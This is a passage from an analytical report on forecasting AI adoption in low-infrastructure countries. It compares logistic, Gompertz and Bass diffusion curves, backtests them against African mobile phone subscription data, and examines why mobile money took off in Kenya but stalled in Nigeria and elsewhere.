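| Curve, starting from 5% | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 20%, *r* = 0.5 | 9.5% | 16.0% | 19.6% |
| Logistic, ceiling 60%, *r* = 0.5 | 11.9% | 31.5% | 55.9% |
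| Logistic, ceiling 60%, *r* = 0.364 | 9.5% | 21.6% | 46.6% |
| Gompertz, ceiling 60%, *c* = 0.214 | 11.9% | 25.6% | 44.8% |
| Logistic, ceiling rising from 20% to 60% over ten years, *r* = 0.5 | 10.1% | 22.6% | 47.9% |

The curves in the first and third rows differ by at most about 0.2 points in the first two years, too little for any survey to detect, but they end 27 points apart. The Gompertz curve has the same ceiling and year-two value as the logistic curve in the second row, but it is 11 points lower by year ten.

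Microsoft's figures for the Global South have the same weakness. They rose from 13.1 percent in the first half of 2025 to 16.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 30 percent fits both figures if *r* is 0.37, and one with a ceiling of 90 percent fits both if *r* is 0.23. The curves differ by less than 0.1 percentage points for the two periods in between. The curve with the lower ceiling gives 25 percent for the spring of 2030 and 29 percent for the spring of 2035, while the other gives 31 and 56 percent.

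A Bass model can forecast poorly when it is fitted to early adoption data. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted one to early data on solar panel adoption and used it to predict later quarters. Its average error was 47 percent, compared with 16 percent for a model of how individual households decide. The paper attributes the larger error to adoption being at an early stage, when it had not yet taken on the S-shape that the Bass formula describes.

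The solar market in *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* was much further along. Growth had peaked in January 2023, and the fitted ceiling was 118,600 installations. Households had installed 112,086 by the end of May 2024, so there was little growth left to forecast. A market's ceiling becomes clear at about this stage, when it is no longer useful for forecasting.

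For AI in low-infrastructure countries, the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from evidence other than the adoption figures, such as how many people will have electricity, a capable phone and AI in a language they can use. The estimate should be a range. Statistical software will always return a single best-fitting ceiling, often to several decimal places, but early in the adoption curve that number means almost nothing.

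### A Gompertz curve for language AI

In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) fitted a Gompertz curve to AI itself. For the years 2020 to 2024, they added up the speakers of every language covered by at least one ready-to-use conversational model. The fitted curve had a displacement of *b* = 0.927 and a growth constant of *c* = 1.31, with an R² of 0.866. Language AI had a lower displacement and a higher growth constant than mobile phones, fixed broadband, personal computers and electric vehicles. They call this "hyper-growth" and conclude that language AI skipped the slow early phase of a normal S-curve.

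The fit is of limited use for forecasting adoption, mainly because the series counts speakers of covered languages rather than users. When a chatbot first covers Hausa, every Hausa speaker enters the total at once, including those with no phone. The total also triple-counts a Nigerian who speaks Hausa, Yoruba and English. The series can therefore jump by tens of millions overnight when a developer adds a language, and its ceiling is the number of speakers of the languages that developers choose to cover.

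The constant *c* is not a yearly rate either, because Occhini and colleagues measured time in standard deviations of the years in each record so that they could compare technologies with records of different lengths. For five yearly figures, one standard deviation is 1.4 years, so a *c* of 1.31 would mean about 0.93 a year. For thirty years of data, it is 8.7 years, so the same *c* would mean 0.15 a year. Using 1.31 as a yearly rate would make the forecast growth much too fast.

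It is doubtful even that the slow phase is missing. If the series has one figure a year, the published parameters put the curve at 0.3 percent of its ceiling in 2020 and at 10, 40, 69 and 86 percent in the next four years. That looks like an ordinary S-curve compressed into five years. The displacement is low mostly because the turning point fell near the middle of the period. Fitting three parameters to five figures also leaves little room to test the curve's shape. The finding that coverage spread very fast still holds. Occhini and colleagues' findings on inequality between languages rest on other data.

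### Moving ceilings and changing products

All the formulas so far treat the ceiling as fixed. That is hard to defend for AI, because the number of people who could use it grows with every new phone mast and every model that handles another language. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls the resulting error "low ceiling bias", where a curve fitted to today's version of a technology levels off too soon because each wave of new abilities raises the limit. Its remedy, designed for firms, adds up three overlapping logistic curves, one each for older machine learning, generative and agentic AI, and autonomous AI, with each wave starting before the previous one has finished.

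Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, let the ceiling grow. In their model each technology follows a logistic curve whose ceiling rises when related technologies are, taken together, more developed than it is, and never falls. They simulated ten technologies, each linked to about five others. The model is theoretical and was built to explain booms and slumps in technology markets, but the idea carries over well to low-infrastructure countries, with smartphones, electricity and mobile coverage as the related technologies. The last row of the table above is a simple version, in which the ceiling rises by four points a year. After two years its curve is hard to distinguish from the one that stops at 20 percent.

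In a model with a moving ceiling, every extra wave or link adds parameters that the forecaster has to guess. With enough of them, the model can fit almost any past data and produce almost any forecast. A moving ceiling is therefore worth using only if the forecaster can measure what moves it, such as smartphone ownership.

AI also changes as it spreads. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that the share of Claude conversations in which the user hands over a whole task rose from 27 to 39 percent in about eight months. Searching electronic sources rose from 0.03 to 0.49 percent of use after Claude gained web search. They conclude that new features led to new kinds of work, as well as speeding up existing work. Hybrid corn changed far less while farmers were adopting it. Ten percent adoption of AI in 2026 means use of a different product than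 10 percent adoption in 2023, and a smooth curve through both hides that difference.

Adoption can also fall, which none of the basic curves allows. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) followed a document analysis tool that a large American company gave to 1,200 workers. It was a separate chatbot for six months, then part of their normal software, then an agent that carried out tasks. Weekly use fell and then recovered. The logistic and Bass curves had typical errors of 1.76 and 1.84, compared with 0.41 for a curve with two components, which still scored much better after a penalty for its extra parameters. This is one company, where managers decide which software people get, but any measure of current users can fall in the same way when people try a chatbot, find that it handles their language badly, and stop.

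### Borrowing from earlier technologies

When a country has only two or three data points, forecasters need another source for the Bass model's parameters. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) divides the options into managers' opinions, the parameters of a similar earlier product, and Bayesian methods, which express the uncertainty about each parameter as a probability distribution. A Bayesian forecast can start with a distribution based on earlier technologies, which each new adoption figure then narrows.

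The Bayesian approach is the best of these for AI in poor countries, because it shows how uncertain the forecast is. If mobile phones, mobile money and the internet reached very different ceilings in a country, the forecast for AI should start with a wide range of ceilings. Early adoption figures will narrow the range for the growth rate fairly soon, but will hardly narrow the range for the ceiling.

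A country's rank in the order of adoption is the safest thing to borrow from earlier technologies, followed by the ceiling on adoption and then its speed. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries rank in a very similar order from one technology to the next, so a country's rank for mobile internet is a good guide to its rank for AI. Speed is a poor guide because newer technologies spread faster. Using a chatbot takes more literacy, data and language coverage than making a phone call, so the ceiling for phones is probably an upper limit for AI until voice services on basic phones become common.

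### Which model for which question

The logistic curve is a sensible default for forecasting the share of a country's adults who will use AI at all by 2030. The forecaster should run it with several ceilings, then do the same with a Gompertz curve. If the two curves differ by ten percentage points, the forecast should be at least that uncertain. For next year's figure, the choice of curve hardly matters, and extending recent growth will do nearly as well.

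The Bass model is better for a new service with a known launch date, such as a government voice line for farmers. The service starts with no users, and the ministry partly controls *p* through radio advertisements and field officers. The ministry can then see whether farmers are joining because of the campaign or because their neighbours did, and spend accordingly.

Questions about economic effects need a model that separates lag from intensity, with data on messages or computing per person. The forecaster can express the result as a usage lag, the number of years since a leading country was at the same level. In an example from Fink and colleagues, Vietnam reached the United States' 1980 level of personal computer use in 1994, a usage lag of 14 years. The three-and-a-half-year figure for the Global South's delay behind the North is also a usage lag, but only for the share of people who use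 AI.

None of these models is suited to predicting when a small, skilled group will be able to misuse a frontier model. An S-curve describes how a population behaves and has no term for the release date of an open-weight model or the skill of a few dozen people.

There is little data for forecasting Nigeria's AI adoption rate in 2030. Microsoft gave the country a regional average in 2025 and a figure of 10.1 percent in early 2026, which is too little to estimate a growth rate with any confidence, let alone a ceiling. Initial estimates of both will have to come from other evidence. The obvious source is mobile phone adoption, because the whole S-curve is already visible in many countries and a forecaster can check how far off a curve fitted to the first few years would have been.

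## Testing the models on mobile telephony

Mobile phones began to spread in most poor countries around 2000, and governments have counted subscriptions every year since, which is long enough to backtest a diffusion model. Most of the counts come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the World Bank republishes them.

The figures in the table below are mobile subscriptions per 100 people. Those for 2003 come from ITU's *African Telecommunication Indicators 2004* (2004). The later ones come from the World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Kenya* and its companion series for Ethiopia and Malawi, and from pages on two country-data websites, StatHub's *Nigeria Technology Statistics* and HistorySaid's *Malawi*.

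| Country | Fixed lines, 2003 | Mobile, 2003 | Mobile, 2008 | Mobile, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1.0 | 5.0 | 41.6 | 120.6 |
| Nigeria | 0.7 | 2.6 | 40.0 | 98.5 |
| Malawi | 0.8 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 61.1 |
| Ethiopia | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 59.9 |

Fixed lines never became common in Kenya or Nigeria. Kenya's peaked at 1.62 per 100 people in 2008 and had fallen to 0.12 by 2020, according to IndexMundi's *Kenya*. Nigeria had about 185,000 fixed lines and 145 million mobile subscriptions by April 2015, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Nigerian Telecommunications Sector* (2015).

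### Why mobile phones spread and landlines did not

A fixed network needs a wire to every customer, while one mobile mast serves everyone within range. When Nigeria's regulator worked out fair charges between networks in 2003, it assumed an investment of $812.50 per fixed-line subscriber and $350 per mobile subscriber. Fixed networks also worked badly. In Kenya, ITU counted 110,000 people on the waiting list for a landline in 2002, with an expected wait of more than ten years, and there were 149 faults a year for every 100 lines.

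Prepaid airtime removed a second obstacle. Landline companies bill customers after they make calls, so they want people with a steady income and a fixed address, whereas prepaid customers pay first. About 98 percent of Kenya's mobile subscribers were on prepaid plans in 2003, when the operator Safaricom began selling a card worth 100 shillings, or $1.27. Getting connected often cost no more than a SIM card and a cheap second-hand or subsidised handset.

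People who could not afford even that could use someone else's phone. Uganda required the operator MTN to install 2,000 payphones in five years, and MTN installed 2,500 in two. Another scheme lent villagers money to buy a phone and sell calls to their neighbours. The phones came with a solar panel or a car battery, so they worked in villages without electricity.

Competition pushed prices down. Nigeria had 25,000 mobile subscribers in 1999. It licensed three operators in 2001 and a fourth in 2002, and by the end of 2003 it had 3.1 million subscribers. The fourth operator, Globacom, launched in August 2003 and billed calls by the second. Two of its rivals soon did the same and cut their prices by about 20 percent.

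Ethiopia kept a state monopoly until 2022 and passed two subscriptions per 100 people in 2008, six years after Kenya. The monopoly probably explains much of the delay, but Ethiopia was also poorer than Kenya, and a monopoly does not always mean slow growth. ITU listed Djibouti and Sudan among Africa's fastest-growing markets between 2000 and 2003, although each had a single operator. Sudan's operator cut prices and extended its network before a rival arrived. Something similar may have happened in Ethiopia, where subscriptions jumped from 37 to 53 per 100 people in 2021, the year before competition began.

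Licences also influenced where people could get a signal. ITU compared mobile coverage across Africa with urbanisation, population density and the number of operators, and none of these explained coverage well. The main factor appeared to be whether the licence required wide coverage and the regulator enforced that requirement. South Africa required its operators to cover 70 percent of the population within four years, and by 2003 they covered 96 percent. Coverage alone did not create customers, however. In 2003 Malawi's networks reached 70 percent of the population, but only about one person in 80 had a subscription.

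### What forecasters expected in 2004

The first set of forecasts in ITU's 2004 report projects mobile subscriptions in 2005 from 2002 figures. ITU expected 7.5 per 100 people in both Kenya and Nigeria, but each reached about 12.8, or 1.7 times the forecast. It expected 0.13 in Ethiopia, which reached 0.52, four times the forecast. Malawi had already passed its 2005 forecast of 1.25 by the end of 2003.

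The second set of forecasts was for 2010. Africa had just under 52 million mobile subscribers at the end of 2003. ITU projected from current trends that there would be about 100 million by 2010, and it cited industry forecasts of 143 million from the UMTS Forum and 200 million from the GSM Association. According to the World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions*, sub-Saharan Africa had 44.1 subscriptions per 100 people in 2010. Even with no population growth after 2003, that would be about 306 million subscriptions, excluding North Africa. The highest forecast was therefore at least a third too low, and ITU's projection was less than a third of the actual number. By May 2008 ITU was saying that growth had "defied all predictions", as *Fast-paced growth in ICT fuels overall economic development in Africa* (2008) reported. Africa had added 65 million subscribers in 2007, more than ITU had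 projected for all seven years to 2010.

Forecasters also underestimated the size of the market. Kenya's regulator estimated in 2004 that the country could have up to 9.4 million subscribers, about 30 per 100 people, and Kenya passed that in 2007. One operator in Nigeria put the potential market at up to 20 million subscribers, an estimate that had already doubled in two years. Nigeria had 19.5 million subscribers at the end of 2005 and 151 million ten years later, according to the National Bureau of Statistics.

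These forecasters had good reason to think mobile adoption was in the middle of an S-curve. ITU's growth rates had been falling since 2000, and the continent had added only slightly more subscribers in 2003 than in 2002. But some of the slowdown came from a shortage of supply. In late 2002 all of Nigeria's operators stopped selling new prepaid packages for about six months because their networks were overloaded, and a black market in starter packs developed. During that period, the subscriber figures measured network capacity, which was far below demand.

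Official incomes also misled forecasters. The average African customer spent $27 a month on mobile service, or $324 a year, while the average official income was $450 a year. ITU concluded that such averages explained little, partly because they miss unreported income. Below $500 a year, the link between a country's income and its mobile subscriptions was weak. A ceiling on subscriptions based on what poor people seemed able to afford was therefore almost certain to be too low.

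The same set of projections was too high for fixed lines in Kenya, forecasting 372,000 in 2005 when the country had 287,000. Mobile phones succeeded, so people who study forecasts of them will mostly find ones that were too low. Forecasts of a product that failed would mostly be too high, and nobody yet knows whether AI will succeed in the poorest countries.

### Running a backtest on Kenya

Would a fitted curve have done better? A backtest answers this in five steps:

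1. Choose a series and a cut-off year, and ignore all later figures.
2. Choose the formula before looking at the outcome.
3. Estimate its parameters using only what was known at the cut-off, including any assumption about the ceiling.
4. Extend the curve and compare it with what happened.
5. Repeat with other cut-offs and other countries, because one good result may be luck.

Step 3 is harder than it looks because agencies revise old data. In 2004 the ITU reported 5.02 subscriptions per 100 people in Kenya for 2003, but the World Bank now reports 4.73. The test below uses the revised series, so it is slightly easier for the models than a real forecast would have been.

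A logistic or Gompertz curve has three unknowns, so three figures at equal intervals determine it exactly. If the figures are *y*₀, *y*₁ and *y*₂, the ceilings are:

Logistic: *K* = (2*y*₀*y*₁*y*₂ − *y*₁²(*y*₀ + *y*₂)) / (*y*₀*y*₂ − *y*₁²)

Gompertz: ln *K* = (ln *y*₀ ln *y*₂ − (ln *y*₁)²) / (ln *y*₀ + ln *y*₂ − 2 ln *y*₁)

Taking the first, third and fifth of the latest five yearly figures gives these results for Kenya, per 100 people:

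| Years used | Logistic ceiling | Gompertz ceiling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, 2001, 2003 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 7.3 in 2004 |
| 2001, 2003, 2005 | None | None | 19.9 in 2006 |
| 2006, 2008, 2010 | 72.7 | 86.3 | 80.1 in 2015, 117.6 in 2020 |
| 2010, 2012, 2014 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 80.1 in 2015, 126.5 in 2024 |

In 2003 both curves showed Kenya close to saturation, but it passed both ceilings within a year. In 2005 neither formula produced a ceiling, because subscriptions had grown 2.5-fold in the first two years and 2.7-fold in the next two, and an S-curve can't be used to estimate a ceiling until percentage growth slows. The last row may be the most worrying. By 2014 growth had almost stopped and the two formulas agreed on a ceiling to within 0.1 points, yet Kenya passed it the following year and was more than 50 points above it a decade later.

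The forecaster cannot estimate a ceiling from the data for 2005 and has to assume one. The next table shows three. The lowest, 30 subscriptions per 100 people, is the regulator's estimate. The highest, 100, would have looked bold for Kenya, although Réunion had already reached 75 in 2003. For each ceiling *K*, the logistic forecast fits a straight line by least squares to the values of ln(*y*/(*K* − *y*)) from 2001 to 2005, extends the line and converts it back. The Gompertz forecast does the same with ln(ln(*K*/*y*)).

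| Assumed ceiling | Logistic, 2010 | Logistic, 2015 | Gompertz, 2010 | Gompertz, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27.5 | 29.8 | 23.6 | 28.3 |
| 60 | 45.4 | 58.5 | 31.9 | 47.0 |
| 100 | 60.6 | 94.5 | 37.4 | 63.7 |
| Actual | 60.0 | 80.1 | 60.0 | 80.1 |

The forecasts for 2015 missed by 14 to 52 points, and most of that variation came from the choice of ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, the logistic curve was almost exactly right for 2010 but 14 points too high for 2015, while the Gompertz curve was too low for both years. Together, these two curves gave a range of 64 to 94 for 2015, which contains the true figure. Adding the 2005 increase of 5.5 points every year gives 68.4, which is closer to the true figure than any of the six curves. That accuracy was lucky, because the same rule applied in 2010 would have given 120.5 for 2015.

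Moving the cut-off to 2010 helps a great deal at first. The Gompertz curve through 2006, 2008 and 2010 gives 81.0 for 2015, less than a point too high, and the logistic curve gives 72.0. But for 2020 the Gompertz forecast is 32 points too low and the logistic forecast is 45 points too low. The choice of years also matters. Fitting the logistic curve through 2002, 2006 and 2010 raises its ceiling from 73 to 93 and moves its 2015 forecast from 8 points too low to 8 points too high.

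Kenya's good result for 2015 does not generalise to Nigeria. With the same years and method, the logistic curve gives 59.3 for 2015 and the Gompertz curve 63.1. The actual figure was 79.1. Both forecasts were 16 to 20 points too low, even though they used data from well past the steepest part of early growth.

### When the count changes instead of the use

Some of these errors have little to do with how many people use phones. A subscription is an active SIM, and CEIC's *Malawi Teledensity* counts a prepaid SIM as active if someone has used it in the last three months. One person can have several, for example to get cheaper calls on each network. Kenya passed 100 subscriptions per 100 people in 2019, and much of its growth after 2015 was probably extra SIMs. Because subscriptions undercounted users in the years when villagers shared a phone and overcounted them later, they make access to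 phones appear to have grown faster than it did.

The number of subscribers per 100 people also depends on the population figure used. According to its *industry overview*, the Nigerian Communications Commission, the country's regulator, used a 2006 estimate of 140 million people until September 2023, when it switched to a projection of 216 million. Dividing 151 million subscribers by 140 million people gives 108 per 100 for the end of 2015, while the World Bank's figure for that year is 79. A forecaster who took the starting level from one source and scored the result against the other would be off by 29 points before any modelling error.

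Regulators can also break a data series by changing what they count. Nigeria's count included every connected line until 2006 and only active lines from 2007. Recorded growth was 69 percent in 2006, 22 percent in 2007 and 52 percent in 2008, so the new definition probably caused the 2007 dip. A forecaster fitting a curve in 2007 would have mistaken the dip for the start of saturation.

A larger break came in 2024, when the World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Nigeria* series fell to 70.8 per 100 people, from 98.5 in 2023. The regulator attributes the drop to the removal of SIMs without a verified national identity number and the correction of a major discrepancy in one operator's figures. It is very unlikely that more than a quarter of the country's phone users gave up their phones. The Ethiopian series has a similar break, falling from 48.0 in 2016 to 36.1 in 2017, and has no figure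 for 2018.

No diffusion model could have predicted these breaks. Microsoft's AI series could easily break in the same way, for instance if the company improves its count of people who use AI only on phones.

### Mobile internet spread more slowly

Internet use is a closer comparison for AI than voice calls are, and in Nigeria it grew much more slowly than mobile subscriptions. According to StatHub, mobile subscriptions rose from 6.5 per 100 people in 2004 to 52.4 in 2010. Internet users rose from 6.8 percent of the population in 2007 to only 19.1 percent in 2013, and did not reach 39.2 percent until 2023.

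Internet use grew by about two percentage points a year from 2009 to 2023, with hardly any sign of the steep middle of an S-curve. The yearly increases are so even that some of the figures are probably estimates that fill gaps between surveys. Even if the path between surveys is uncertain, the level after sixteen years is far below that of voice.

Counting subscriptions instead of people would overstate internet use. Nigeria had 86.9 million internet subscriptions on its main mobile networks in April 2015, or roughly 46 per 100 people at the population implied by the World Bank's figures. That year, 22.5 percent of people used the internet.

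Mobile internet grew more slowly than basic phone service, even though mobile companies already had the masts, shops and customers. Users also needed a more capable handset, money for data and a reason to go online in their own language. Many people within reach of a signal are still offline because they lack one or more of these, and this usage gap also limits the spread of AI.

### How large the errors are, and what carries over

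Kenya in 2005 is a reasonable guide for forecasts that start when about a tenth of the population uses a technology. The six curves missed Kenya's 2010 figure by 1 to 36 points, and all but one were too low. Even with data up to 2010, they missed the 2015 figure by 1 to 8 points in Kenya and by 16 to 20 in Nigeria. A margin of three or four points is therefore far too narrow for a five-year forecast of AI use in a low-infrastructure country.

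Some features of the curve generalize across countries better than others, and rank order generalizes best. Kenya, Nigeria, Malawi and Ethiopia ranked in that order in both 2003 and 2023, although each country's figure rose at least twentyfold. This agrees with the cross-technology evidence that countries keep their relative positions, but it covers only four countries.

Speed carries over less reliably. Starting from about seven subscriptions per 100 people, these countries progressed as follows:

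| Country | Starting point | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 7.3 in 2004 | 60.0 after 6 years |
| Nigeria | 6.5 in 2004 | 52.4 after 6 years |
| Ethiopia | 7.6 in 2010 | 48.0 after 6 years |
| Malawi | 7.7 in 2007 | 46.8 after 12 years |

Ethiopia started six years behind Kenya and then grew at nearly the same pace under a monopoly, although the 2016 figure may include inactive lines that later disappeared from the count. Malawi took twice as long to reach the same level. *Diffusion of digital mobile telephony* (Rouvinen, 2006) used a Gompertz model to compare developed and developing countries and found no significant difference in speed once other factors were held constant. Competition between operators sped up diffusion in both groups, while competition between technical standards slowed it. An earlier version, *Diffusion of Digital Mobile Telephony*, covered 200 countries in the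 1990s and found that starting late helped developing countries catch up. The factors held constant include the number of potential users and openness to trade, so a forecaster can't assume that a country like Malawi will match Kenya's speed unless its market is also similar.

Adoption ceilings transfer worst from one country to another. Botswana had 158 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2015 (World Bank, *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Botswana*), while Malawi had 61 eight years later. Start dates also transfer badly because they depend on decisions such as when a government issues licences, though a forecaster can sometimes anticipate those decisions.

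The two paths above give a wide first range for AI use in Nigeria, which Microsoft puts at 10.1 percent in early 2026. If AI use grows from that level as Nigerian internet use did, it would reach about 20 percent four years later. If it grows as mobile subscriptions did, it would reach about 43 percent. The lower end deserves more weight because the subscription figures count SIMs rather than people, and because chatbots' requirements are closer to those of the internet than to those of voice calls. However, AI could spread faster than the internet did, because people who already use the internet don't need to get a phone or a connection before trying AI, an advantage Nigeria's first internet users lacked.

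## Testing the models on mobile money, and when leapfrogging happens

Mobile phones eventually spread in every country in the last backtest, so the forecasters' errors were about how quickly and how widely they would spread. Mobile money, which lets people store and send money by phone without a bank account, is a harder test because it took off in some poor countries and was barely adopted in others. It is also the best-known example of leapfrogging, a term Aron (2017) uses for its spread among people whom conventional banks could not serve at a reasonable cost.

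### How M-Pesa works and how fast it spread

Before mobile money existed, Kenyans sent each other prepaid airtime, and the recipient sold it to a local broker for cash. Safaricom, the country's largest mobile operator, turned this habit into a service in March 2007. It called the service M-Pesa, from "mobile" and the Swahili word for money. Jack and Suri (2011), in *Mobile Money*, describe how a transfer works:

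1. The sender registers with an identity document at an agent, usually a shop or petrol station with another business to run.
2. The sender hands over cash, and the agent credits the sender's account with the same value in electronic money.
3. The sender chooses an amount and a phone number from a menu on a basic phone, and the transfer travels as a text message.
4. The recipient sells the electronic money to any agent for cash.

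Deposits were free, sending money cost about 40 US cents, and withdrawing $100 cost about $1. Safaricom keeps the customers' cash in trust accounts at commercial banks. Agents buy their own stock of electronic money, initially worth $1,000 according to *Mobile Money* (Suri, 2017), and have to guess each day how much electronic money and cash they will need.

By December 2007, nearly 10,000 people a day were registering for M-Pesa. The agents could not keep up at first, and the number of users per agent rose from 200 to 1,000 in the first year. In surveys of about 2,000 households reported by the Center for Global Development, the share using M-Pesa rose from 43 to 70 percent in the ten months to autumn 2009. Over the same months, the share of users without a bank account rose from 25 to 50 percent, so the service was reaching poorer people quickly. By 2014, 97 percent of households had an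 M-Pesa account.

That last figure counts households with at least one user. In early 2014, Kenya had 102 registered mobile money accounts and 48 active ones for every 100 adults, according to *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite* (Evans and Pirchio, 2015).

### Where mobile money stalled

South Africa had mobile money more than two years before Kenya did. Evans and Pirchio's data give this comparison, in which the figure for India covers only one of its 15 schemes:

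| Country | First launch | Active users, share of phone users | Agents per 10,000 adults | Who could lead a scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | March 2007 | 39.9% after 7 years | 48 | Phone operators or banks |
| Tanzania | April 2008 | 40.1% after 5 years | 56 | Phone operators or banks |
| Nigeria | February 2011 | 0.3% after 2 years | 4 | Banks and other firms, but not phone operators |
| South Africa | November 2004 | 0.3% after 8 years | 1 | Banks |
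| India | November 2007 | 1.0% after 6 years | 2 | Banks |

Product quality does not explain these differences. Vodacom ran M-Pesa in both Tanzania and South Africa, but only the Tanzanian service became popular.

Evans and Pirchio explain the pattern through critical mass. People have little reason to open an account if there is nobody to pay and no agent nearby, and shopkeepers have little reason to become agents without customers. If a scheme grows too slowly, its first users lose interest and leave, which makes it less attractive to everyone else. Past a certain size, each new user or agent attracts more of both and growth becomes explosive, which they call ignition.

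They studied 22 developing countries and judged that mobile money had grown explosively in eight, grown weakly in three and failed in eight. It was too early to judge two others, and one had too little data. Where growth was explosive, the median time from the first launch to ignition was 17 months. In the eight countries where mobile money failed, it had been running for a median of 63 months.

### What explains the difference

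Regulation most clearly separates the successes from the failures. Seven of the eight explosive successes let phone operators or other non-banks run schemes with few restrictions. The exception was Bangladesh, where a bank's affiliate built a service that worked on every major network. Seven of the eight failures had rules that gave banks a central role or limited the operators, and the exception was Burkina Faso. If regulation made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in a hundred times. However, Evans and Pirchio classified the rules by judgement, after they knew which countries had succeeded.

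Evans and Pirchio say they cannot separate the effect of poverty from that of regulation. Median income per person was $1,007 in the explosive group and $2,296 among the failures. People without banks or good roads gain more from sending money by phone, but their governments may also regulate lightly because they have few banks to protect. Poverty was not enough by itself, since mobile money failed in Madagascar, Burkina Faso and Haiti, where incomes were below $1,007.

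Sri Lanka's bank-centred mobile money schemes failed to take off after 2007. The central bank then allowed non-banks to offer the service, and the largest phone operator signed up a million customers in the first year, though only a fifth of them were active. This comparison within one country supports the regulatory explanation, but the provider changed along with the rules.

Agent density is harder to interpret. The explosive group had a median of 27.6 agents per 10,000 adults, compared with 2.7 among the failures. Across nine countries, the correlation between active agents and active users was 0.79, but it falls to 0.40 without Kenya. Pakistan had more agents per adult than Zimbabwe but far fewer active account holders, partly because most Pakistani customers paid an agent to make transfers for them. Agents and customers also attract each other, so agent density may be more useful as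 an early sign of take-off than as an explanation of it.

Safaricom's dominance is another common explanation. It had nearly 80 percent of Kenya's mobile customers in the early years, so most people a customer might want to pay were already on its network. Evans and Pirchio found that smaller operators could run successful schemes too, but their data suggest that a dominant operator may speed up take-off:

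| Country | Largest operator's share of phone customers | Months from first launch to take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 68% | 11 |
| Zimbabwe | 63% | 2 |
| Rwanda | 50% | 29 to 35 |
| Uganda | 49% | 10 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 36% | 45 |
| Tanzania | 36% | 36 to 48 |

Six countries are too few to settle whether a dominant operator helps mobile money succeed, and the market shares date from different years. Mobile money failed in Mexico and Haiti even though the largest operator had 71 percent of customers in Mexico and 66 percent in Haiti.

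*Seeking Fertile Grounds for Mobile Money* (2009) pointed to demand instead, arguing that Safaricom had a large domestic market for remittances, the money that workers in cities send home. Phones later carried 90 percent of domestic remittances in Kenya. VoxDev's *Mobile Money* cautions that it is hard to establish what caused mobile money to succeed. Rules, poverty, agents and market structure varied together in a few countries, so a forecaster can use them to judge the odds of success but should not treat any one of them as the cause.

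### What a Kenyan curve would have predicted for Nigeria

A forecaster in early 2011 might have used Kenya as the model for Nigeria's new schemes. A logistic curve through Kenya's 43 and 70 percent, with a ceiling of 100 percent of households, has a growth rate of about 1.35 a year and reaches its halfway point 21 months after launch. If the same curve starts in February 2011, it reaches about 78 percent of Nigerian households by October 2013.

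Nigeria's 19 schemes had a total of 430,000 active users that month. Even if each user lived in a separate household of five, that is about 1 percent of households. A cautious forecaster who halved the ceiling and assumed everything would take twice as long would still have predicted 18 percent. No reasonable adjustment to the curve would have helped, because a logistic curve always grows until it nears its ceiling.

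A model with a critical mass can stall. If *T* is the threshold and *y*, *r* and *K* are the adoption rate, growth rate and ceiling as before, the simplest version is:

d*y*/d*t* = *r* *y* (*y*/*T* − 1)(1 − *y*/*K*)

Adoption shrinks towards zero below *T*, where the middle bracket is negative, and grows towards *K* above it. With a threshold of 5 percent and a ceiling of 80 percent, adoption eventually falls to zero if a launch campaign signs up 4 percent of people, but reaches 80 percent if the campaign signs up 6 percent. Growth is close to zero just below and just above the threshold, so early data may not show whether adoption is shrinking or growing.

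Nobody can measure *T* before a launch, so the practical solution is to forecast the probability of take-off separately from the speed. Evans and Pirchio's success rate can't be used as that probability, because they picked countries to include similar numbers of successes and failures. Suri's data are a better starting point. At the end of 2015, mobile money accounts outnumbered bank accounts in 19 of the 93 countries with a mobile money service, which suggests that it took off in roughly one in five of them.

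In the 22-country sample, light rules were seven times as common among explosive successes as among failures, and restrictive rules were seven times as common among failures. Multiplying the earlier odds of 19 to 74 by seven gives a 64 percent chance of take-off under light rules, and dividing them by seven gives 4 percent under restrictive ones. A factor of seven is probably too high, since it comes from 16 countries that Evans and Pirchio classified with hindsight. A factor of three gives 44 and 8 percent. With either factor, a forecaster who knew Nigeria's rules should have thought a stall much more likely than a boom like Kenya's.

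The forecaster should also report both outcomes instead of their average. If there is a 30 percent chance of reaching 78 percent of households and a 70 percent chance of staying at 1 percent, the average is 24 percent, which neither outcome would produce.

A forecaster in 2011 could not have known all this. Evans and Pirchio's comparison did not exist yet, and Jack and Suri listed Tanzania and South Africa as places where similar services had spread much less than in Kenya, though Tanzania soon caught up.

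### Stalls can end

Evans and Pirchio's data cast doubt on their conclusion that ignition happens "quickly or not at all". Côte d'Ivoire took off 45 months after its first launch, but Nigeria's schemes were only 47 months old and Mexico's 36 when Evans and Pirchio classified them as failures in 2015. Any country that took off later would have counted as a failure.

At least one stalled market probably took off later. Burkina Faso, classed among the failures, reached the highest of five categories for the prevalence of mobile money in 2025, according to *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026) from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. In India, by contrast, digital payment services such as Paytm made immense gains after the government withdrew the two highest-value banknotes in late 2016, Suri reports. A forecast that allows for a stall therefore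 also needs a yearly chance that a new company, a change in the rules or some other shock will end the stall.

Worldwide, the GSMA counted 2.3 billion registered accounts in 2025, up from 411 million at the end of 2015. People used only 593 million of them, or 25.7 percent, in a given month, although this was the highest rate since 2021. The regional figures differ widely:

| Region | Registered accounts | Used in the past month | Share used |
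|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 537 million | 193 million | 36% |
| West Africa | 517 million | 104 million | 20% |
| Southern Africa | 33 million | 5 million | 15% |

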